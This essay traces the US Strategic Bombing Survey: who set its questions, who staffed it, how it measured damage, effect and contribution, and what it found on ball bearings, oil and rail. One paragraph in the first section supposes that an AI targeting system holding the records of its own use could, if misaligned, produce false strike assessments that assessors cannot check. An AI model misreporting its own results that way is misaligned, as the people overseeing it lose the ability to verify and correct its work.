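# Postwar Assessments of Weapons and the Military Roles They Decide, from the Strategic Bombing Survey to AI

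## What a postwar weapons assessment is and what it can decide

A postwar weapons assessment is an official study of how well a weapon or way of fighting worked in a war that has just ended. Governments commission these studies partly to prepare for the next war and partly to settle arguments at home. Armed forces improvise during a war by setting up new commands, giving existing ones new powers and spending heavily on whatever seems to work. After the war, a government has to decide which of these arrangements to make permanent, and on what evidence.

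The best-known case is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), the official 1944–47 study of what bombing did to Germany and Japan. The Army Air Forces (AAF), the air arm of the US Army, had a stake in its findings. The AAF had gained near-independence within the Army in March 1942, but only under emergency powers. Wolk (1996) points out in *Toward Independence*, an official Air Force history, that this reorganization would expire six months after the war. To keep the AAF's position after that, airmen had to persuade Congress to pass a law, and proof that bombing had mattered would help them.

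### Damage, effect and contribution

"Did the bombing work?" can be a question about damage, effect or contribution. *Damage* is what the bombs broke. *Effect* is what the enemy could no longer do as a result. *Contribution* is how far that changed the outcome of the war. One can easily be large while another is small, as happened with the bombing of the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt.

About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt when the attacks began. On October 14, 1943, the AAF sent 228 bombers there and lost 62. The survivors bombed accurately for the time. Of 1,122 high-explosive bombs, 143 fell on the factory area and 88 of those were direct hits, according to the National WWII Museum's *“Black Thursday” October 14, 1943*. Three days later, Brigadier General Anderson of the US Eighth Air Force gave the press his interpretation of photographs of the site.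 The *Otago Daily Times* reported in *Works Inactive* (1943) that the entire works had stopped and that the Germans might eventually restore them to a quarter of capacity.

The bearing plants were producing again within six weeks, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’*, an Air Force history article. The bombs had wrecked the buildings, but many of the machine tools under the rubble were mostly undamaged, and German industry covered the gap from stockpiles and outside suppliers. After the war, investigators examined the industry's records and questioned the officials who had run it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found no evidence that the attacks on the plants had any measurable effect on essential war production.

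Nothing suggests that Anderson was lying. He had a picture of damage and read an effect off it.

The loss also looks smaller when it is measured across a whole industry or in finished weapons rather than at the bombed plant. After an earlier raid, in August 1943, output at Schweinfurt fell to 35 percent of its old level. After the October raid, German bearing production as a whole fell by 10 percent, according to the National WWII Museum. These figures come from different raids, so they aren't strictly comparable. The loss in finished weapons was too small to detect. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008) explains two terms wartime economists used for what absorbed such losses. *Depth* is how long the enemy takes to feel a shortage of tanks or fighters after losing a plant. *Cushion* is how much loss from any one industry the enemy's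 forces can absorb. Germany had more of both than Allied planners had realized.

A campaign can also fail by one measure and still contribute a great deal. In the last week of February 1944 bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than it had in January. Judged by factory output, the campaign failed. But the bombers came with long-range escort fighters under orders to seek combat, and Germany lost planes and experienced pilots so fast that by spring, as the Survey reported, its air force had ceased to be an effective opponent. The campaign's large contribution came through the air battle and hardly at all through the damage on the ground.

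A weapon's peacetime role depends on its contribution to winning wars. "Roles and missions" is the American term for the formal division of tasks, and so of budgets and authority, among the armed services. To give a weapon its own service, a legislature needs to believe that the weapon helps win wars, not just that it damages buildings. That belief is always a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if the weapon had not been used or had been used against different targets, which photographs cannot show.

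Most of the information an air force collects during a war concerns damage. Battle damage assessment is the estimate of what a strike hit and how badly, and in the 1940s it relied heavily on reconnaissance photographs. *BDA* (Ehlers 2005), a dissertation by an Air Force officer, defends the analysts who did this work. It argues that they gave commanders accurate reports of what the bombing was achieving in three campaigns, against the railroads of France and Belgium, the German oil industry, and Germany's own railroads and waterways, and that all three campaigns were decisive for Allied victory. This corrects the Schweinfurt story, but the Allies fought these campaigns after they had won air supremacy. Even an accurate report that a refinery has stopped doesn't establish how many weeks the stoppage took off the war.

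Other branches of the military can judge their success more easily than air forces can. Gentile (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, points out that an infantry commander usually attacks a unit much like his own and can judge success by the ground gained and the losses on each side. An airman attacking a power station has to understand how an entire economy fits together before he can tell whether he has achieved anything.

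### The theory on trial

McMullen (2001), in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*, borrows a definition of strategic bombing as direct attack on the most important elements of an enemy's capacity to make war, such as industry, communications and civilian morale, rather than on the units and equipment of its armed forces. McMullen adds that the bombers carry out this mission independently of any campaign on land or at sea. If bombers can do this without an army, it is hard to say why an army should command them. The theory of strategic bombing and the demand for independence from the army had developed together.

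The Italian general Giulio Douhet had argued in 1921 that bombers could win a war quickly by attacking cities and breaking the morale of the people in them. American airmen took a different line. At the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama, where the Army taught its air officers, the instructor Muir Fairchild told students in 1939 that nobody could say how hard one had to hit a population to break its will, and that killing civilians might even stiffen it. He proposed attacking what he called the national economic structure. Haywood Hansell, another instructor, later set the school's theory down as five propositions, which McMullen reproduces. In short:

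1. A modern power depends on industrial and economic systems, both to arm its forces and to keep its people alive. Disrupting those systems undermines its capability *and* its will to fight.
2. The systems contain critical points whose loss will bring them down, and bombers can hit those points accurately enough.
3. Massed bombers can get through air defenses without unacceptable losses.
4. With the right choice of targets, their destruction can fatally weaken an industrial nation and bring victory through air power.
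5. If the enemy still holds out, the bombers may as a last resort attack cities, preferably to make them unlivable rather than to kill indiscriminately.

The evidence for all this was thin. Instructors often cited a strike at a door-latch maker that had halted car production across the United States, and a flood that had stopped the supply of a spring needed to fit aircraft propellers. They also analyzed New York City as a practice target. One lecturer said that 18 bombs would black out the whole metropolitan area for many months if every bomb hit the right spot, and invited students to add their own allowance for misses. That allowance needed to be large, because the Survey later found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

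The instructors knew some of their own limits. Fairchild called his analysis of American industry somewhat "amateurish" and said that the job needed economists and statisticians. Airmen gave less attention to the weakest step in their argument, and Gentile notes that they explained only loosely why wrecked industry should lead a population to give up.

The theory still became a war plan. In August 1941 four former instructors, including Hansell, drew up the AAF's first plan for defeating Germany. They listed 154 targets: 50 in electric power, 47 in transport, 27 synthetic fuel plants and 30 belonging to the aircraft industry and its metal suppliers. They reckoned that six months of bombing at full strength should be enough and might make an invasion unnecessary. The plan called for precision bombing, which means aiming at a particular plant or rail yard. By 1942 Britain's Royal Air Force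 had committed itself to area bombing, which means aiming at a whole district of a city. By the end of the war there were two bombing doctrines to judge, each backed by an air force.

### What each service stood to gain or lose

The AAF wanted to become a separate service that could draw up its own requirements and take its own budget to Congress. For most of the interwar period, the War Department had regarded supporting ground troops as aviation's main job, and airmen resented this. The war gave them much of what they wanted. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the AAF, sat with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and from April 1944 he directly commanded the long-range bombers meant for Japan. But these were wartime arrangements, and the men who had built the theory understood how much a favorable study could help them. Laurence Kuter, who had helped write the 1941 plan, was the AAF's chief planner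 by April 1944. In a line that Gentile quotes, he said of the coming Survey, "Our entire future air policy might well be determined from the report."

The Navy mostly stood to lose. It had its own aircraft and had long thought of itself as the country's first line of defense. Admiral James Richardson, the senior naval member of a committee that the Joint Chiefs set up in 1944 to study postwar organization, freely admitted that his main worry was that a new air force would take the Navy's planes. Naval leaders remembered that Britain had folded its naval air service into the Royal Air Force in 1918. They also feared for the Marine Corps, and they disliked the idea of a single defense secretary who could cut requests that, in their view, only sailors understood. Wolk calls the Navy's leadership "unreconstructed," a judgment that may be biased because the Air Force published the book. But Richardson's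 admission is on the record, and his fear was reasonable.

The Army's leaders wanted *unification*, the bringing of the services under a single defense department. Unification, which came in 1947, also made the Air Force separate, so the Army stood to lose its entire air arm, including the planes its soldiers relied on. Generals George Marshall and Dwight Eisenhower supported it because they expected small budgets after the war. They thought separate departments would fight over the money and buy the same things twice, and they wanted one department to weigh all the requests together. Eisenhower told the Senate in November 1945 that he would not have dared the Normandy landings without the air forces. He was crediting them with making a land invasion possible, whereas the Tactical School had hoped air power would make one unnecessary.

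Having a stake in an assessment's verdict doesn't prove that anyone distorted it. McMullen, an Air Force officer, grants that AAF leaders had an ulterior motive but still judges the Survey sound overall. Gentile, an Army officer, holds that an impartial evaluation was never really possible.

### From charter to decision

An assessment passes through five stages between the end of a war and a new law. The first is the *charter*, in which someone with authority sets the questions and chooses the people who will answer them. Investigators then gather *evidence*. According to Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012), the Survey's basic questions were what the bombers had hit, how badly they had damaged it, and what effect this had on the enemy's war effort. Inspectors can answer the first two by observation. The last requires *inference*, the step from records and ruins to claims about effect and contribution,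 which is where most of the counterfactuals enter. Paul Nitze, one of the Survey's directors, said in April 1946 that there could be little argument about the facts, but that "it is when we get to the conclusions that the trouble arises."

*Drafting* comes next. The Survey produced more than 330 reports and annexes. By McMullen's account, only six carried the chairman's official seal, but officers and legislators could quote from the others too. Last comes the *institutional decision*, in which people who did none of the research use the text to assign roles, money and authority. Anyone with a stake in that decision has a reason to care about the charter.

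Whether an assessment was conducted well does not settle whether its conclusions are correct. Reviewing Gentile's *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, Meilinger (2001) complained roughly that measuring what bombing achieved is a different task from examining how the Survey did its work. Meilinger is a retired Air Force colonel and took a side in the dispute, but the distinction holds. Evidence that the AAF influenced the Survey's questions does not show that bombing failed.

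Artificial intelligence raises the same question as earlier weapons, but the evidence can be harder to check. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir-built software for finding, ranking and assigning targets and reviewing strikes. In 1945 the evidence about bombing came from both the AAF's photographs and mission reports and the production records of German firms and ministries, which the Survey's staff found in bank vaults, barns and, twice, coffins. Investigators could therefore check the AAF's records against ground truth, meaning what people find at the site itself or in the enemy's own files. An AI system that keeps the records of its own use may hold most of the evidence, including which targets it proposed, on what data, what a human approved and how the strike was scored afterward. Those records could be wrong because of an ordinary fault or because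 the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developers and users intend. Either kind of error would begin in the damage assessment and carry into every later judgment about effect and contribution, and an assessor who works only from those records has nothing to check them against.

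## Setting the questions and choosing the assessors

In late 1943, a year before the Survey began, General Arnold of the AAF convened a Committee of Historians to judge strategic bombing, and the AAF's leaders disliked its answer. Arnold wanted to know what Allied bombing had done to Germany's war potential and morale, and whether it could knock Germany out of the war in the first three months of 1944. He asked for an objective study from a civilian point of view. The members included Carl Becker of Cornell, Henry Commager of Columbia, Dumas Malone of Harvard, and Louis Gottschalk and Bernadotte Schmitt of Chicago. They had about two months and worked from secret intelligence reports.

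Gentile, who reconstructs the episode from AAF files, shows that the committee members worried about evidence from the start. Gottschalk wanted to settle what makes something a fact before anyone tried to measure one. When the committee delivered its report in January 1944, the members warned Arnold that some things in war "cannot be assessed" and may still matter more than anything that can be.

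The historians still concluded that, although German consumers were short of goods, bombing had nowhere dealt war production a crippling blow. They found no conclusive evidence that it had weakened the Nazi government's hold on the country. They thought that heavier mass bombing, combined with further defeats, was almost certain to break the German will to resist. But they judged that Germany's final collapse would require a large-scale invasion, and they saw no substantial evidence that bombing could end the war in early 1944.

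General Kuter, the AAF's chief planner, called the report "cold" and "unimaginative" and advised Arnold to send it back for filing, which would have kept it from President Roosevelt. He did have an argument. The historians had concentrated on housing, morale and manpower, so in his view they had mainly judged the British campaign against cities and neglected the American one against industry. If the bombers had gone in full strength for aircraft, ball bearings, rubber and oil, he wrote, Germany would already be in an extremely critical position. (The Survey later supported him on oil, though not on ball bearings.)

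Arnold did forward the forty-two-page report to Roosevelt, but he changed its conclusion in his covering memorandum. The historians had written that after an invasion Germany could neither resist the Allied armies for long nor stop bombers from destroying its industries and cities. Arnold conceded that bombing would not end the war within three months. He then told Roosevelt that surrender would come when Germany, for lack of air defenses, could not "maintain resistance to ground operations or prevent destruction by aerial bombardment." This is nearly the historians' wording, but it omits the invasion, so a reader can take the "or" as offering two ways to win, one of them from the air alone, as Gentile does. Arnold added that the report tended to confirm the AAF's "essential theses."

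### A survey proposed by the airmen

Two months later AAF officers proposed a far larger study. In late March 1944 Major Ralph Colbert, an intelligence officer in Washington, suggested sending experts into Germany to establish the facts about the bombing. Within days, the headquarters of General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, made a similar proposal. The Survey's published reports attribute its mandate to the President, but McMullen states plainly that the idea was not Roosevelt's. In Air Force Magazine (1973) the historian David MacIsaac traces it to officers around Muir Fairchild, the former Tactical School instructor. On any of these accounts, the request for an assessment came from the weapon's operator, the service that had run it and had an interest in the verdict.

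Colbert wanted the experts to analyze the "accomplishments and potentialities" of air power as an independent instrument of military policy. The AAF used similar phrases in its letters about the project for months. This wording all but presupposes that air power had accomplished something, even if only a little.

The airmen meant to use the results for the war against Japan, where lessons from Germany might still help, and for the peacetime air force, the subject of Kuter's remark that April about future air policy. In June Spaatz agreed with Arnold that they should stress Japan and the shortage of time, and leave the detailed work on doctrine until later. Kuter told Spaatz that this would avoid a long debate "along abstract lines." Gentile thinks the airmen feared that the Army and the Navy would otherwise accuse the AAF of caring more about its own future than about victory.

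At least one officer doubted the argument from Japan. Colonel John McCormick, on the personnel staff, told Kuter that the AAF would use its full force against Japan whatever a survey of Germany found. The purpose was still real, since the planners who chose targets in the Far East later sent in their own questions and wanted the answers. But the urgency was also convenient, because it let the AAF start a study of its own postwar claims without having to argue for one.

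### No joint survey with the British

The Royal Air Force had bombed Germany alongside the Americans, and the British wanted a joint investigation. In May, Spaatz urged Arnold to resist. He wanted an American survey "staffed from American personnel from top to bottom," and by the end of the month he had an agreement that the two countries would share data but write separate evaluations.

He reasoned that the results would shape American air doctrine and defense policy, an interest no other country could fully share. The AAF also suspected that the British would use a joint survey to justify area bombing. Its intelligence chief, General Thomas White, wanted the American survey to compare what precision and area bombing had each achieved, so the AAF planned to judge British bombing in a survey it refused to let the British join.

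A joint survey might not have been fairer. British members would have had good reason to challenge flattering claims about precision bombing, and Americans could have done the same for area bombing. But both air forces believed in bombing, and members of a joint committee could easily have agreed not to criticize each other. Sharing the data matters more here than the number of committees, because two separate studies of the same data at least let later readers compare them.

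### The question that dropped out

Before the Normandy landings, Kuter asked AAF staff offices to suggest questions, and civilian target advisers also contributed. One reply came from the Economic Objectives Unit, a group of American analysts in London who helped choose targets. They proposed studying how long the Germans took to repair damaged plants, and how well producers could pool what was left and keep producing at a lower level. They also asked whether the United States had been right to put so much of its resources into air power, but advised treating this wider question as secondary because it could lead to "broad historical and even sociological speculation."

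The advice made some sense. Inspectors can find out how long a refinery stood idle, but not what army the United States would have built with the same steel and men. Still, a legislature dividing a defense budget needs at least a rough answer to the wider question.

In July Kuter gave the preliminary planning to Colonel Theodore Koenig. Koenig's assistant, Major Thomas Upton, reviewed the proposals and tried to keep the survey broad. He wrote that its primary purpose should be to judge the "relative importance" of strategic bombing in military operations as a whole. He thought no eminent public figure would agree to lead a narrower study. Koenig preferred "an intensive survey of bombing effects" to a long study of the war and the AAF's part in it. By September Koenig had sketched five divisions, for physical damage, strategic operations, economics, political matters and morale, and military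 analysis.

The plan still covered morale, but more narrowly. The historians had asked whether bombing might break a country's will to fight, while the AAF's planners mostly wanted to know whether frightened and homeless workers produced less. The AAF's air inspector, for instance, wanted to know how bombing had affected morale "as it affected war production."

The official letters were much broader than this plan. On September 9, Roosevelt asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson for an impartial and expert study, adding that its value would depend on the quality and impartiality of the people who made it. On November 3, Stimson invited Franklin D'Olier to lead the Survey, telling him that its findings would help evaluate the importance of air power as an instrument of strategy and guide the future development of the air forces. The Survey's staff would therefore study damage and effect, while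 readers would use the results to judge air power's contribution and even the shape of the armed forces. The mismatch is also visible in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* on the Pacific war, where the directors declined to apportion credit for victory among the Allied forces but offered a general appraisal "as to the future."

It also explains why some arguments about bombing never ended. MacIsaac complained in the 1973 article about critics such as J. F. C. Fuller, a British general and historian, who held that the resources spent on bombers might have done more as landing craft, transport planes or anti-submarine aircraft. Defenders of bombing have answered such critics with the Survey's findings, but those findings could not settle the question because Koenig had left that comparison out.

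### Who would answer

Arnold and Spaatz wanted a civilian chairman so that the public would accept the report as impartial. Spaatz suggested a well-known publisher, jurist or university president. Their first choice was James Conant, the president of Harvard, but Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime scientific research, would not release him. Arthur Sulzberger of the *New York Times* and Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both declined. According to John Kenneth Galbraith, who later ran the Survey's economic division, a Harvard professor working for American intelligence advised against taking the post because he expected the AAF to interfere heavily.

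D'Olier, the fifteenth name on the list, was 68, the president of the Prudential Insurance Company and a former national commander of the American Legion, the veterans' organization. His place on the list suggests that the AAF was looking for someone with a reputation, though it doesn't show that he was biased or incompetent. He contributed little beyond that reputation. Galbraith called him an "amiable figurehead," and Gentile credits him with no meaningful intellectual contribution. His deputy Henry Alexander, a New York banker and lawyer, ran the work from day to day.

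The AAF looked for staff with experience in economic research or industry. It did not consider historians, except for the officer who wrote the Survey's own history. There were good reasons to want economists, whom Fairchild had called for before the war. The economist Milton Friedman, whom the Air & Space Forces Association cites, thought that social scientists had been useful in the war because they coped with poor data better than physical scientists did. But the AAF had also just heard from a committee of historians. Edward Mead Earle, the Princeton scholar who had overseen the committee for Arnold, described its members as "one big headache." Paul Nitze, who came to the Survey from Wall Street, later said that his task had been to put "calipers" on something that people thought immeasurable, and Becker and his colleagues on the committee had told Arnold that parts of it could not be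 measured.

MacIsaac also noticed the gap. In his 1976 book, the first full history of the Survey, he praised the work but thought it would have gained from a historian like Carl Becker, someone never quite sure of cause and effect. Gentile points out that MacIsaac apparently did not know Becker himself had already worked for Arnold.

Colonel Guido Perera, a Boston lawyer, had the most influence over the other appointments. He had belonged from the start to the Committee of Operations Analysts, a largely civilian group that Arnold had set up in December 1942 to recommend targets. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, planners based the Anglo-American bombing offensive against Germany substantially on the committee's report of March 1943. Perera now advised D'Olier to divide the Survey along lines close to the committee's own. He also suggested division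 heads, most of whom he had met before the war or through the committee. They included George Ball, a lawyer who had worked with him on the committee's reports, and his friend Nitze, who in turn recommended Galbraith.

Perera told Nitze that he wanted people who knew nothing about air power and had never been involved with it. Nitze fitted that description, but Ball did not. The newcomers also learned about air power from its operators, and people who start without opinions may adopt those of their teachers. Fairchild, by then a general, explained the theory to D'Olier and Perera in October 1944, and Nitze spent a week learning about bombing from a wing commander of the Eighth Air Force.

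Major General Orvil Anderson of the AAF already had strong opinions when he took charge of the Survey's military analysis division. He had helped plan the air war and flown missions over Germany, and he professed a "consuming ambition" for the AAF's future. The Survey needed someone who understood operations, but that person could have advised the division without running it and writing its report.

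### Was the Survey impartial?

MacIsaac was an Air Force major teaching at the Air Force Academy when he defended the Survey in Air Force Magazine (1970). He pointed to the quality of the work, in which hundreds of experts visited targets, interviewed survivors of every rank and cross-checked what they heard. He also wrote that neither Arnold nor Spaatz put any pressure on the directors. Arnold repeatedly avoided chances to discuss the work with them, and Spaatz was amused that such important men spent so much time on the obvious. D'Olier had told his directors in April 1945 that the AAF had never shown the slightest inclination to interfere.

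Gentile accepts most of this. He argues that the AAF did not need to interfere in 1945 because it had already decided the survey's questions, its divisions and the kind of people who would staff them during 1944. MacIsaac's evidence that the generals did not interfere covers too late a period to rebut this argument.

One reason McMullen gives for trusting the Survey is that AAF leaders had seen for themselves what bombing did and needed only a credible body to tell the public. This is at least as good a reason for caution, since it assumes the success that the Survey was supposed to examine. He is more persuasive about the chain of command. The civilian directors controlled the organization and conduct of the work and reported to the Secretary of War, not to any AAF general.

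The best evidence for judging these positions is the Survey's criticism of the AAF's choice of targets. The chairman's report on Europe named synthetic rubber and electric power as industries against which the Allies might have used bombers more effectively, and some of the specialists were amazed that the Allies had ignored targets in the specialists' fields for so long. The criticism about electric power also applied to one of the Survey's own leaders, Perera, whose target committee had moved German electricity from first to thirteenth on its priority list, believing that bombers could not paralyze it. If Perera chose colleagues to protect the committee's record, his choice did not prevent this criticism.

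This counts heavily against any suggestion that the AAF arranged a favorable verdict, but less against Gentile's argument. Complaining that the bombers should have hit power stations assumes that bombing an economy is a good way to fight. The Survey's terms made it easy to report that the AAF had bombed the wrong factories, but very hard to report that the country should have built fewer bombers. Gentile expects disputes over targets but none over whether strategic bombing deserved its place.

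Gentile goes too far if "never really a possibility" means that the AAF had fixed the result. A study of effects can find that they were very small, and some of the Survey's studies did. Galbraith recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that the Air Force saw the findings on ball bearings and aircraft plants as "deeply inimical to its mission," and that the Survey published them only after bitter argument. He was defending his own work, but the published findings are as unwelcome as he says. The airmen were confident, but Gentile himself notes that they knew they were taking a risk. The Survey's terms protected them from one kind of bad answer, but not from a finding that the bombing had little effect.

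Meilinger's review of Gentile distinguishes how the Survey worked from how effective the bombing was. Even with a slanted charter, that distinction holds up well for findings about a particular industry. A historian can check the Survey's claims about German power stations against German documents, and Koenig's memoranda do not change what those documents show. The distinction is weaker for the claim that air power was "decisive." The word implies a comparison with the armies, the navies and other uses of the money. The Survey's planners had set that comparison aside, which a reader can learn only by studying how the Survey worked.

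### Reading a charter

An air force can make its record look better by choosing which wars to study. No study on the Survey's scale followed Korea or Vietnam. McMullen suspects that the results there looked less decisive, though he admits he has not developed the argument. Gentile argues that none was done because those wars did not fit the airmen's idea of how to use bombers. The next comparable study came after the 1991 Gulf War, which the Air Force regarded as a great success. Even if every study were honest, together they would still make bombers look more effective than they were. A reader should therefore ask what else the sponsor could have assessed but didn't.

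The drafts of a charter are often more useful than the signed version. Stimson's letter alone suggests that the Survey was free to question the whole bombing effort, but the staff papers show that Koenig had narrowed the task. When a charter's question is broad, the reader should look for the list of tasks the staff received, then work out the most damaging answer those tasks could produce. The Survey's tasks could at worst have shown that the bombers had hit the wrong targets and achieved little. That finding would have hurt the AAF badly, so the Survey was a real test of the bombing campaign, though not of the decision to build the bombers.

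An eminent chairman is weak evidence of independence. Better evidence is who drew up the list of candidates and what those people had decided during the war. Including rival services also helps. General Marshall pressed Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, to appoint a naval officer equal in rank to the Army's representatives, and McMullen treats this balance as a check on all of them. But the check works only where the rivals disagree. According to Gentile, the Navy came to share the basic theory of strategic bombing after the war and fought the Air Force mainly over methods. A naval officer was well placed to dispute the AAF's share of the credit, but much less likely to question whether the theory was sound.

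## Measuring what bombing did and how much it contributed

In August 1941, three years before the Survey began, the British civil servant David Bensusan-Butt showed how inaccurate bomber crews' reports could be. The Royal Air Force was bombing Germany at night and relied mainly on its crews' claims to know what it had attacked. Some aircraft had also taken photographs as they bombed, and Lord Cherwell, the government's chief scientific adviser, had Bensusan-Butt, his assistant, compare 633 of these photographs with the claims.

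Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Fandom's *Butt Report* puts the share at two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. Five miles is a loose standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles, nearly 700 times the area of the 1,000-foot-radius circle in which the Americans later counted their hits.

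Crews could make errors this large in good faith. A navigator who had flown for hours in the dark and mistaken one town for another still saw bombs burst and fires start, just as he expected. The findings shocked many people, though fewer inside the RAF, where many already knew how hard it was to find a target at night. Even so, the claims went uncorrected until an outsider checked them against a different kind of record, which did not depend on what the crews believed.

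Photographs could show only where a bomber had been, so investigators had to go into Germany and examine its records to learn what bombing had done to the war economy.

### Opening the books in Germany

The Survey's field teams followed the Allied armies so closely that four of its people were killed. They hurried because records disappear in a retreat. At each bombed site, a team assessed the physical damage, collected production figures, questioned managers and workers, and wrote up the results in a standard form. The teams could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. Analysts then used the findings from individual plants to assess the effects of bombing on each industry, and then on the war economy.

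The directors soon lost interest in physical damage. Nitze had most of the Physical Damage Division's staff moved to other divisions, as Gentile recounts, and one of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel John Bereta, complained bitterly that an economist thought he could judge weapons from statistics. Bereta's work was useful for designing bombs, but the bombing of Schweinfurt had already shown that damage to buildings reveals little about output.

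Production records are also limited because they show what a factory made, not what it would have made without the bombing. In January 1945 the chairman's office told the teams to start from German production plans, but warned that subtracting actual from planned output would "by no means yield the loss due to bombing." A plan might have been too ambitious, or the factory might have lacked steel or workers.

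George Ball's Area Studies Division had a better method. It compared how far plants in raided areas fell short of their plans with how far undamaged plants in unraided areas fell short of theirs. With each shortfall expressed as a share of planned output, the estimate is roughly:

loss from the raid ≈ shortfall in raided areas − shortfall in unraided areas

As a hypothetical example, if raided plants produced 20 percent less than planned and unraided plants produced 8 percent less, the raids would account for about 12 percentage points of the shortfall. Economists now call this kind of comparison "difference in differences."

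Comparing raided and unraided plants works only if the unraided plants show what would have happened in the raided ones, and a raid on one city can easily affect another. If factories elsewhere run short of parts from the bombed city, their output falls too, and the raid looks less harmful than it was. If they take over its orders, their output rises, and the national loss looks larger than it was. From the autumn of 1944, attacks on the railways disrupted production almost everywhere, leaving very few unaffected plants for comparison. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey admitted that it could not separate the effect of the later area raids from everything else then wrecking German industry, though it had no doubt that the raids mattered.

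Analysts filled many of the gaps by questioning German officials. The most important was Albert Speer, the armaments minister, whom Ball, Galbraith and Nitze questioned for six days at Flensburg in late May 1945. Ball compared the experience to "stumbling on the page of answers" after months of working on a puzzle. Galbraith then drafted a summary of his division's findings and, by his own account, relied heavily on the judgment of men like Speer. Speer later recalled "a great sense of affinity" with his interrogators.

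That affinity is a reason to treat Speer's testimony with care. He had run the industries whose performance the Survey was measuring, so he was as much an operator as any American general, and as a prisoner he had reasons to please his captors. Armament output had tripled under him, but the Survey's directors took this mainly as a sign of how little Germany had mobilized its industry before 1942. Other witnesses were less useful, including Hermann Goering, the former commander of the German air force, who told his interrogators, "The more I have been asked about these things, the clearer they become."

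Documents also needed checking. German figures show that the air force accepted a peak of 3,375 new fighters in September 1944, yet only a minority of that year's planes appeared in combat. The Survey investigated carefully but could not determine what had happened to the rest. The air force might have lost them on the way to their bases or lacked the fuel and pilots to fly them, and some might have existed only in inflated statistics. The Survey's directors were more modest about these numbers than a later essay, *Determining the Effects of the Allied Air Offensive*, which calls the Survey's findings "unimpeachable."

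Even so, evidence from inside Germany was far better than anything available from a distance. During the war the *New York Times* reported that bombing had cut production in the Ruhr by half. In secret minutes that the Survey captured, Hitler ordered his officials not to contradict the story, because it gave the impression he wanted. But steel producers' records showed that the RAF's attacks in 1943 had reduced the Ruhr's steel output by only about 10 percent, and that air raid alerts had caused more lost production than bomb damage did.

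Morale was the hardest thing to measure. The psychologist Rensis Likert's Morale Division interviewed German civilians and read captured mail. It counted direct expressions of lowered morale in 14 percent of the letters, but people living in a police state had good reason to leave such feelings out, so the figure is hard to interpret. The interviews also had problems. According to Gentile, the analysts drugged some interviewees to relax them, and asked for a fast-acting sedative that would dissolve in a cocktail.

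The division concluded that bombing had seriously depressed German civilians but had not stopped them working, observing that discouraged workers were "not necessarily unproductive workers." This answered the AAF planners' question, which was about labor. Whether despair could have ended the war in some other way received much less attention. Speer told his interrogators that after the RAF firebombed Hamburg in the summer of 1943, he had warned Hitler that six or eight more such raids would be a huge shock to arms production and to German morale. Ball found this "curious," but the strategist Bernard Brodie later took it seriously and suggested that equally heavy attacks on many other cities in rapid succession might have had a far greater effect. Nobody can test that, because the RAF didn't manage such a series. It destroyed one city after another over the following months, but the Survey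 found that none of those raids shook Germany as Hamburg had.

The focus on labor also shaped how the Survey assessed deaths. It estimated that air attack had killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left 7.5 million homeless. The Area Studies Division analyzed casualties, along with absenteeism, as a cause of lost working hours. Gentile observes that the death of a child or pensioner counted only through some indirect effect on output.

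### What happened to German output

German arms production rose for most of the war despite the bombing. The German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. Tank output peaked in December 1944, five months before the surrender. The Survey found that the RAF's city attacks before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected war production.

Its directors noted that rising output was "not conclusive" by itself, since production might have risen faster without the raids, so they relied on a closer study of ten bombed cities. Production in those cities fell moderately after each raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. The raids burned the centers of German cities, while most factories stood around the edges. In Hamburg, the Area Studies Division judged that concentrated attacks on particular targets had disrupted vital production more than the burning of workers'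 districts had.

The picture changed in 1944, when the bombers turned to fuel and transport and dropped far more bombs. The figures that the Survey recovered show how unevenly the economy broke down:

| Measure | Earlier level | During the attacks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the synthetic fuel plants, tons a month | 316,000 (average before the attacks) | 107,000 (June 1944) | 17,000 (September 1944) |
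| Aviation gasoline from those plants, tons a month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 30,000 (July 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) |
| Freight cars loaded, per week | 900,000 (mid-August 1944) | 550,000 (late December 1944) | 214,000 (early March 1945) |
| Tanks and related vehicles built, per month | 1,616 (August 1944) | 1,552 (September 1944) | 1,854 (December 1944) |

By December 1944, Germany could barely fuel the tanks it was producing, and its railway was losing the ability to move them. An assessor who looked only at tank production would have concluded that bombing had failed.

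The railway mattered because it carried the coal that the economy ran on. The main rail district of the Ruhr provided 21,400 cars a day for coal at the start of 1944, about 12,000 after the September raids, and 9,000 by January 1945. The railway burned coal too, and its stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. The Survey judged this the blow that "completely disorganized the German economy." Nitze admitted that it had come too late for a clear-cut demonstration, because the armies were closing in at the same time.

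Accuracy improved as well. Over the whole war, a fifth of bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, but in February 1945, 70 percent did. A target that survived a raid in 1943 might not have survived one in late 1944, so the early raids may have failed because the AAF attacked too lightly rather than because it chose the wrong targets.

### Oil, from the plant to the front

Oil is the clearest case for tracing how bomb damage contributed to Germany's defeat. Germany got all its aviation gasoline from synthetic fuel plants, the largest of which was Leuna. American bombers shut it down on May 12, 1944. Photographs taken the next day would have shown a plant that had stopped operating, but several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. The bombers returned on May 28, and by early July Leuna had recovered to 75 percent of capacity. The bombers hit it again on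 July 7, and production restarted two days later.

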